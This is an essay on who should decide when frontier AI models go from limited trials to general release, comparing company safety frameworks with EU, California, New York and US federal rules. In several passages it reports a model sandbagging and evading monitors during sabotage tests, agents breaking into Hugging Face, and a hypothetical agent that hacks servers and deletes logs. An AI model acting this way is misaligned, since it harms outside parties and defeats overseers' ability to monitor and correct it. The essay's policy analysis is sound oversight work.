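The weak point is the word "sufficiently". A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse. For the Astra release, for example, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not say what rate would have been too low.

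The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases the decision on "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, and general release can happen only after a corporate governance body finds that case adequate. As at OpenAI, the company judges adequacy itself, without a numerical pass mark.

### Anthropic's move from tests to judgement

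Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required the company to run specified tests at set intervals. It could continue if the tests ruled out a dangerous ability, and otherwise had to put a listed set of safeguards in place first. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the specified tests with a broader argument that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, but still promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

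The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic stopped listing the controls that future capability levels would require, because it had found such lists "overly rigid". It now assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It also split its old commitments into plans it expects to carry out regardless of what others do and industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone.

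Anthropic gave two reasons for rewriting its policy. The first was that the tests were no longer giving clear answers. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling it out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The second was that if one careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses influence.

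The first reason is convincing. When a model passes every test that was supposed to show it was harmless, or the tests no longer match the danger, a fixed rule gives a precise result that doesn't measure the relevant risk. An overall judgement can consider how abilities, safeguards and monitoring work together. Anthropic has also committed to saying when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

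The second reason is more worrying, because every developer can use it at once. Anthropic does promise to delay if it has a clear lead with a model that passes its research automation threshold, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments for their own models. Otherwise, it has stated no level of risk at which it would be barred from releasing a model.

Outsiders also lost a way to show that the company had broken its own rules. In 2024 Anthropic admitted in a review of its own compliance that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left basic prompting techniques out of some tests, and had not designed the tests in one area to show the required safety margin. These failings were small, but the rules were specific enough for anyone with the facts to identify them. Under the new policy, an outsider can check that a report exists and that the right people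 approved it. An outside firm checks this about once a year, but Anthropic limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". To challenge a release, a critic now has to show that Anthropic weighed the risks and benefits badly, which is much harder than showing that it missed a deadline.

### What a safety case for general release must add

A safety case, which is used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. It can restore some of the checkability that Anthropic gave up, because it divides an overall judgement into claims that critics can challenge one at a time.

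Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to this form. It argues that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, based on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. In one section Claude reviews the assessment, but this is not an independent review because Claude is Anthropic's own model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, is more tentative. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

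The words "in a given use" matter most for the step from trial to general release. OpenAI's framework lists three claims a developer can make about malicious users: that they can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, and that the people with access won't try to misuse it. In a trial with 20 vetted companies, the developer can base nearly its whole case on the last claim. It then needs evidence about who the users are, how well they protect their accounts and how fast it can cut them off.

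A developer can't make that claim about a general release, so it has to rely on the other two. Anthropic made the same distinction in its 2024 policy, which required intensive attack testing before general access, but only access controls and monitoring for sufficiently trusted users.

A general release takes more evidence than a trial with 20 friendly customers. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which would hardly matter in such a trial. But if an attacker makes ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and Astra has classifiers and monitoring behind its refusals, so this is not an estimate of how often attacks on Astra succeed. It does show that a refusal rate that sounds high can't support a general release by itself.

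To justify general release, the developer therefore has to show that it can detect an attack and cut off the user before serious damage is done, and that people it has banned can't simply open new accounts. It also needs evidence about the model's own misbehaviour across many more tasks and tools than a trial includes.

OpenAI reported that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that it was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions without being told to. That may be a good trade, but in a proper safety case, the developer would specify how much better a model must behave to make up for being harder to monitor.

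Under OpenAI's framework, gradually widening access while watching for abuse counts as evidence that trusted access works. Relying on that evidence is reasonable when going from 20 vetted companies to 200, but not when opening the model to everyone.

### Conflicts of interest and rules that change

The chief executive who decides whether a model is safe enough to sell is also responsible for sales. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and began presenting its planned share sale to investors the next day, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. There is no sign that the share sale affected the decision, but a delay that week would have been expensive and awkward.

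Anthropic's best answer is the Trust. In April, Anthropic strengthened it by letting it order outside reviews and approve the reviewers, a real check that has no equivalent in OpenAI's published procedure. But a report needs the Trust's approval only when marginal risk plays "a major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who sign the report, makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy.

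Companies can also change the rules. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. Some changes, such as the Trust's new powers, tightened the policy, while others loosened it. Since July, for example, Anthropic has had to show the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. The board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes them with a log.

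OpenAI's framework has a more troubling history. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had dropped a promise not to release any model above "medium" risk. Some safety experts nevertheless praised the new version for its clearer categories. The new version required staff to "halt further development" of a model with critical cyber capabilities until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that capability level.

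OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned training run and was preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was critical, and launched it two days later, apparently before publishing the new framework.

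OpenAI could reply that it had worked out the necessary safeguards by the time it confirmed the finding, and its post of 1 September did describe the dangers those safeguards had to cover. That reading of the rule is fair but generous. The company set the standard for its first critical model while preparing to sell it, and then found that the model met that standard.

Both companies call their policies living documents, which is reasonable, since nobody in 2023 could have written good tests for the models of 2026. But a company could update its rules and still promise to judge each model by the rules in force when testing began, or to let an independent body approve any exception. Neither company's policy includes either promise.

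### Outside scores

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the French non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' written frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and who is responsible for them. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a capability level at which they would pause development.

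The scores measure what companies wrote down rather than how carefully they behave, and they depend on which criteria the researchers chose. A company can score badly and still make a good decision, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. The outside reviews and public reports in the new policy might raise Anthropic's score, but the policy still contains no numerical limit on risk.

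### When staff disagree

Employees see evidence that outsiders don't, so their dissent could be a valuable check. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. At OpenAI, employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but neither company's policy lets staff delay a release.

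Employees who remain unconvinced can resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did so in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. Someone can therefore share much of Coxon's fear about where AI is heading and still think today's model is safe to release.

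By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The August pause partly supports that reply, although it came after a serious incident. In August the Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

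Robinson's complaint is hard to dismiss because outsiders learn about OpenAI's decisions mainly from the kind of report he oversaw. It matters more when a policy relies on judgement, since outsiders then have to trust the people making it. Still, two resignations don't prove that any particular release was unsafe, and people who leave in protest are not a representative sample of staff. In November Axios reported wider doubts among staff at both companies about releasing their strongest internal models.

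Anthropic does not defend company control as the best long-term arrangement. The company writes in its policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

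## The view that the developer should decide but answer to the law

Amodei's phrase "willing (or required)" leaves room for an arrangement between company discretion and government permission. Under this arrangement, the developer decides when a model moves from trial to general release, without needing anyone's approval. But the developer must publish its reasons or file them with a public body, and it faces penalties if they are false or if it ignores its own policy. The European Union and California already have laws of this kind, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

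### Reasons instead of permission

The best argument for this arrangement is that governments don't yet know enough to write good release standards, but they can make companies produce the missing evidence without holding up every model in the meantime. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in bad policy, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. Companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and the government checks their claims about those practices.

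Anthropic's experience supports leaving the details to companies. If a legislature had copied the company's 2023 tests into law, it would now be enforcing tests that Anthropic no longer relies on. AEI, a think tank, is usually wary of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) accepts mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

A law that only requires a company to publish its reasons for releasing a model also avoids a wait for approval. The company can release the model the same day, and outsiders can criticise its reasons. By contrast, GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in a government-approved preview, and the public never learned what officials were looking for.

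Such a law also makes voluntary promises harder to abandon. When OpenAI dropped its promise not to release models above "medium" risk in 2025, no law required it to explain why. California law would now require it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

### How a company decides under the EU rules

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for these developers: evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

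The procedure is in a Code of Practice from July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, while a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on systemic risk, sets out these steps:

1. The company writes a framework explaining how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
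2. It identifies the systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model, and analyses each one.
3. It compares the results with its own limits. These are normally measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached, and the company must leave a safety margin for whatever its tests may have missed.
4. If it finds every risk acceptable, it may go ahead. Otherwise it has to add protections and repeat the assessment, and in the meantime restrict the model or hold it back.

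Under the European Commission's text, the company sets its own limit and decides whether to release the model, as under Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. But the company must set a limit with a safety margin and defend the result to a public body.

Signatories to the EU's code must give the AI Office a Model Report before placing a model on the market, as the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The report covers how the model should behave, its risks, the protections and any outside evaluations. Signatories must also justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

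The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, or finish reading it, before the model goes on sale. In some cases the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim report with its reasons. The Code requires the company to publish only a summary, and only where publication would help assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators. According to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is awkward because qualified evaluators may be hardest to find for the newest and most dangerous abilities.

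These duties begin when a company first supplies the model for use in Europe as part of its business, even free of charge. A trial with selected European customers can therefore count as placing the model on the market, so the report may be due before the trial rather than before general release. The company must reassess the model later if something materially undermines its reasons. Opening a model to everyone would undermine reasons based on 20 trusted users, but the Code has no separate procedure for the end of a trial.

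### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If these aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The company then has to provide access, which can include the source code.

Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can tell a company to meet its obligations, or to add protections if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also tell the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these orders "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

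Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that enforcement would start on 2 August 2026 for new models and 2 August 2027 for existing ones. The Commission can therefore already use these powers against models launched under the new rules, which would include Astra and Fable 5.2 wherever their developers offer them in the EU.

The EU system is much stronger than a reporting law because the Commission can restrict a model. It still differs from a licence because the Commission has to justify stopping a release, and the release goes ahead if the Commission does nothing.

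### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives the state no power to stop a release. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

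By the day it deploys a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders took part. It can do this in a system card, and it may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Every three months or so, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of risk from its internal use of models.

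"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A purely experimental trial therefore doesn't trigger the report, but a programme like Glasswing, whose partners use the model for real work, probably does. If so, the developer publishes its report when the trial begins and may not have to publish another at general release unless it has substantially modified the model. The main disclosure the state requires would then come before the trial had produced any evidence.

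The developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most kinds of incident count only if the harm has already happened. Legislators added this restriction late, while cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Legislature.

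*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state found that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. This is a serious failure in a law meant mainly to gather evidence, because a government would want to study an attack by a company's agents on an outside firm before something worse happens. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, said Newsom should have signed SB 1047. *The Frontier Act*, a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, would count loss of control as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

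### How New York lost its bar on risky releases

New York came closer to regulating the release itself. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A company would still have decided for itself whether to release a model, but the state could have argued in court that the decision was unreasonable, even if the company had explained it honestly.

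Industry groups opposed the bill. One of them, quoted in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, said developers couldn't foresee every harmful use and predicted that companies would stop offering advanced models in New York. The point about foreseeing harm is a fair objection to strict liability for all harm, but a weaker one to a ban on unreasonable risk, since a court could hardly call a developer unreasonable for missing a harm nobody could have foreseen.

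Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement she signed on 27 March 2026 dropped the ban. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that it also removed the requirement for a yearly independent audit and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

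The final text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), copies most of SB 53 but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider requiring more disclosure. California's law gives no agency comparable rule-making power.

One clause forbids large developers from deploying a model in New York unless they have filed a statement and paid their share of the office's costs. But the statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the office can't refuse the filing on safety grounds. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

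CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine AI safety frameworks, finds that across American states the toughest bills fail and modest ones that resemble existing industry practice become law. These laws are easier to comply with as a result, but they mostly require the leading companies to keep doing what they were already doing.

### A rare failure in a trial

Suppose a large American company tries out a coding agent with 200 vetted businesses, some of them in Europe. The model is big enough for all three laws to cover it. In 2 of 100,000 tasks, the agent lacks the permissions to finish its work, so it breaks into another company's server and deletes the log entries that would have revealed the break-in. Nobody is hurt and the damage is small. The developer adds a monitor that would have caught both cases, and wants to release the agent to everyone. At ten million tasks a day,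 the original failure rate would mean about 200 break-ins daily, so the safety of the release depends almost entirely on the monitor.

| | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer do before release? | Check the new evidence against its own risk limits, and reassess the model if its earlier reasons no longer hold | Follow its own framework, and publish a risk summary if it has not already done so | The same as in California, and have its ownership statement on file |
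| Must it report the break-ins? | Yes, within five days, if they amount to a serious cybersecurity breach | Within 15 days, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Can the authorities stop the release? | The Commission can, if it has sufficient grounds | Not under SB 53 | Not under the RAISE Act |
| What does the law leave open? | How reliable the monitor has to be | Whether the public hears of the break-ins | Whether the new office will require more disclosure |

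In both states, the company could honestly write that its agent had committed two break-ins, that it expected the monitor to stop most others, and that it accepted the remaining risk. If its framework allowed this, the release would be legal under these laws even if most experts thought it reckless. Describing the break-ins as minor glitches would be legally riskier, because both laws prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

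In Europe, the AI Office could demand the logs and run its own tests of the monitor. It might not do so before general release, because the developer does not have to wait for the Office's answer.

### Reasons a regulator can't reproduce

A regulator can check, without rerunning a company's tests, whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether the company's conclusion follows from the results, and whether the conditions the company said would undermine its case have since occurred. Anthropic missed one of its own testing deadlines before SB 53 existed. Under that law, California could in principle fine a company for doing the same.

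A regulator can't tell from documents whether the tests were any good. If a model hid an ability, or testers didn't try hard enough to break its safeguards, an honest report on it will look as reassuring as one on a safe model. Finding such problems takes access to the model and people who know how to test it.

The EU has a right to access, but the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter doubted that it had enough people. In July 2025, they called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and said that following developments at the frontier was nobody's job there. More staff won't completely solve the problem, because safety benchmarks for systemic risk are still under development, according to the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Until they are ready, a regulator could repeat a company's test perfectly and still not know what result was good enough.

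SB 53 gives California neither the access nor an equivalent testing body. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic means of verification, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's whistleblower protection helps because staff who assess these risks may know when a report is misleading. The final version of New York's law left out the equivalent protection.

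Making companies obey their own policies also gives them a reason to write vague ones, which are harder to break. Anthropic's less specific policy came out less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic gave other reasons for it, which were fairly persuasive, but the law gave the company no incentive to be more exact. Commenters on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* debated a similar worry, that penalties for false statements might lead companies to say less about catastrophic risk. One replied that the penalties do more good than harm as long as the law also requires enough detail. SB 53 lists topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of detail.

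### Fines and irreversible harm

A fine deters a company if breaking the rule is expected to cost more than it gains. Suppose waiting another month to finish a promised test would cost a developer $50 million in sales. If it releases early and is certain to pay California's maximum fine of $1 million for that violation, it still comes out $49 million ahead. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Several violations would cost more, and lawsuits and bad publicity could cost much more, but the fine alone is too small to deter an early release like this one.

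The EU's penalty of 3% of turnover is more serious. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, enough to make a month's delay look cheap if the company expects the Commission to catch a violation.

Bigger fines would not fix a more basic problem. The two state laws punish missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and broken promises, but not the decision to take a large risk. A company that discloses the danger and follows its policy faces none of these penalties, even if the model goes on to kill people. Victims might sue under other laws, but compensation can't undo mass deaths.

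Penalties work better against violations that happen before any harm does. If a required report is missing on launch day, everyone can see that, and the state can sue then. But the reports have to contain enough information to act on, and someone has to have the power to act. Of the three laws, only the AI Act gives a public body the power to restrict a dangerous model before it does harm, and even that comes too late once people have downloaded the weights.

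### Carnegie's gaps and the replies

Carnegie's report supports SB 53 but finds that California still has to work out which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how to sort through incident reports. It also concludes that the state needs stronger outside evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Since finishing work on the report, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports and another has joined Anthropic.

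Coverage is an urgent question because training methods keep getting more efficient. If a developer achieves frontier abilities with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, California's law imposes no duties for that model, however dangerous it is. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EU's lower threshold avoids this gap but may soon cover hundreds of models, while the Code's drafters planned for 5 to 15 companies.

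Illinois has gone further than California or New York on outside evaluation. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of large developers. California has so far chosen a voluntary scheme for approved auditors and a compulsory register of auditors from 2029, but as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. An audit would help with false or incomplete reports, but it would do less about a bad decision that the developer explained honestly, unless the auditor also had a standard for judging the decision.

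Governor Newsom's government in California has now proposed such a standard. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published eight days after Carnegie's report, it announced recommendations that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety rules. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

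These proposals address the main weakness of SB 53, that a company can comply by explaining a bad decision well. But they also lose some of the law's appeal, because the state would have to write standards it may not yet know how to write, and companies might have to wait for testers. They would also be slow to take effect. Moses notes that new state laws normally take effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would usually apply from 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to make it urgent.

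## The view that national security agencies should decide

The main reason to give national security agencies a say in when a model goes on general release, or even the final word, is that governments hold some of the important evidence about models that help attackers, and that evidence is secret. Published reports and audits are less suited to such models because they work best when a company can write down its evidence and outsiders can judge it.

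### What agencies know and can do

Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into a certain industrial controller. The company can measure how often the attack works, but it probably doesn't know whether a hostile government already has the same attack, or which power stations use the controller. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems, might know both. That information could support releasing the model as well as restricting it, since the model adds less danger if hostile governments have had the attack for years.

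Agencies can also use the time before release to strengthen defences. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, to issue binding directives that speed up the defence of federal systems. CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. A separate clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Anthropic could choose good partners for Project Glasswing, but it had no authority to order federal agencies to fix their systems.

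The House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), warns that advanced models can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human input. A company that releases such a model exposes hospitals and power companies to risks they never agreed to. Governments don't let arms makers decide alone who can buy missiles, and some people in the AI industry accept a similar principle for AI. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* quotes an OpenAI executive who told Politico, "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally."

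This is a good case for involving the agencies, but a weaker one for letting them decide alone. The NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones, so it has its own reasons to want a powerful hacking tool early and to keep it from others. Officials also get more blame for failing to prevent an attack than for delaying a useful product. And the NSA knows much more about cyberattacks than about the good a model might do in a school or a laboratory.

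American agencies also can't hold back foreign models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). David Sacks responded, "This is how you lose the AI race." If a foreign competitor will offer a comparable model in six weeks, holding back an American one gives defenders at most a six-week head start, which may still be worth having, but only if they use it to fix vulnerabilities.

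### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The order's procedure for frontier models has four parts:

1. The Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests, for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. They also settle the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), CISA and others.
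3. Developers that join a voluntary framework can ask whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners who get early access.

The second part is ambiguous because "such a determination" could refer to the threshold itself or to whether a particular model crosses it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) and Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* both take it to mean that the NSA decides which models are covered. Law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body.

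The 30 days of government access come before the limited trial, so they end well before general release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to 20 partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. The government's access would start on 30 January at the earliest and end when the partners got the model, a month before the public did. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, and Just Security reports that the cut helped win over a sceptical industry.

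The order has no rule for what happens next. As Just Security points out, the order doesn't define "trusted partner", limit how long partners have early access, or set terms for anyone else to get the model. A company and the government could agree to restrict a model to partners indefinitely. The order provides for government testing before a limited trial, but not for anyone to examine what the trial reveals. If the 20 partners discovered in March that the model sometimes attacked other companies' servers, the 30 days would already have passed.

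The threshold also covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help design a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it. A test of hacking ability also would not show whether a model is likely to hack someone without permission, as OpenAI's unreleased model did to Hugging Face.

The order sets no test that a developer must pass before the general release of a covered model. The benchmark is meant to measure how dangerous a model could be, and the order doesn't mention testing a model's safeguards. A benchmark of raw ability would rate Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same, although Anthropic thought Fable could be released to the public only because of its classifiers.

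Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because section 5 preserves whatever powers other laws give government departments. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

Even the voluntary part may leave companies less choice than it seems to. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessments. It quoted Christopher Koopman, who runs the pro-innovation Abundance Institute, complaining that the designation rests on "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Developers can't opt out once a model is on sale, because the NSA can test it like any other customer. Before release, though, the agency can't do much testing unless the developer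 provides access.

### The framework nobody has published

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and the White House said they met the deadline. But according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests measure offensive cyber abilities and that officials were discussing the next steps.

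Later in the summer, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA has a key role in the testing and wants access to "all" models, but its deputy director didn't name the companies taking part. According to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large AI companies had read the framework by September, while open-source developers had mostly been unable to. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework.

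The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

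Meanwhile, the administration has made looser arrangements with the companies. On 29 September the White House announced an accord whose terms Basu (2026) summed up as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Ten days later its AI task force declared that reporting and fixing security incidents was mandatory, but Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force named no penalties or means of enforcement.

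On 3 December the task force and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on deadlines for parts of the accord. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord isn't binding, and nothing reported so far would let an auditor delay a release. This arrangement is a considerable retreat, at least in public, from June, when officials were approving OpenAI's customers.

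### Who tests first

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official told Politico that the rule applied "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model.

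Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that only a set of US organisations could have it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. If the institute had to wait for the Americans but the companies didn't, the institute would be testing models the public already had.

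The US government relented within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that developers could again share models with the institute before release.

A government can reasonably want to patch its own systems first. But the delay could have removed a useful check, since the institute's brief look at Fable 5 in June produced some of the best public evidence against releasing it. The episode also exposed a problem with letting one country's security agencies decide, because people all over the world use these models and the NSA's job is to protect the United States.

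### Testing, advising and stopping

A government "review" of a model can mean different things. Testing produces findings, such as how often a jailbreak works. Advising means telling the developer or another official what to do about those findings. Stopping a release requires the legal power to overrule a developer that disagrees. The bodies involved in 2026 have different combinations of these roles.

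| Body | Does it test? | Does it advise on release? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
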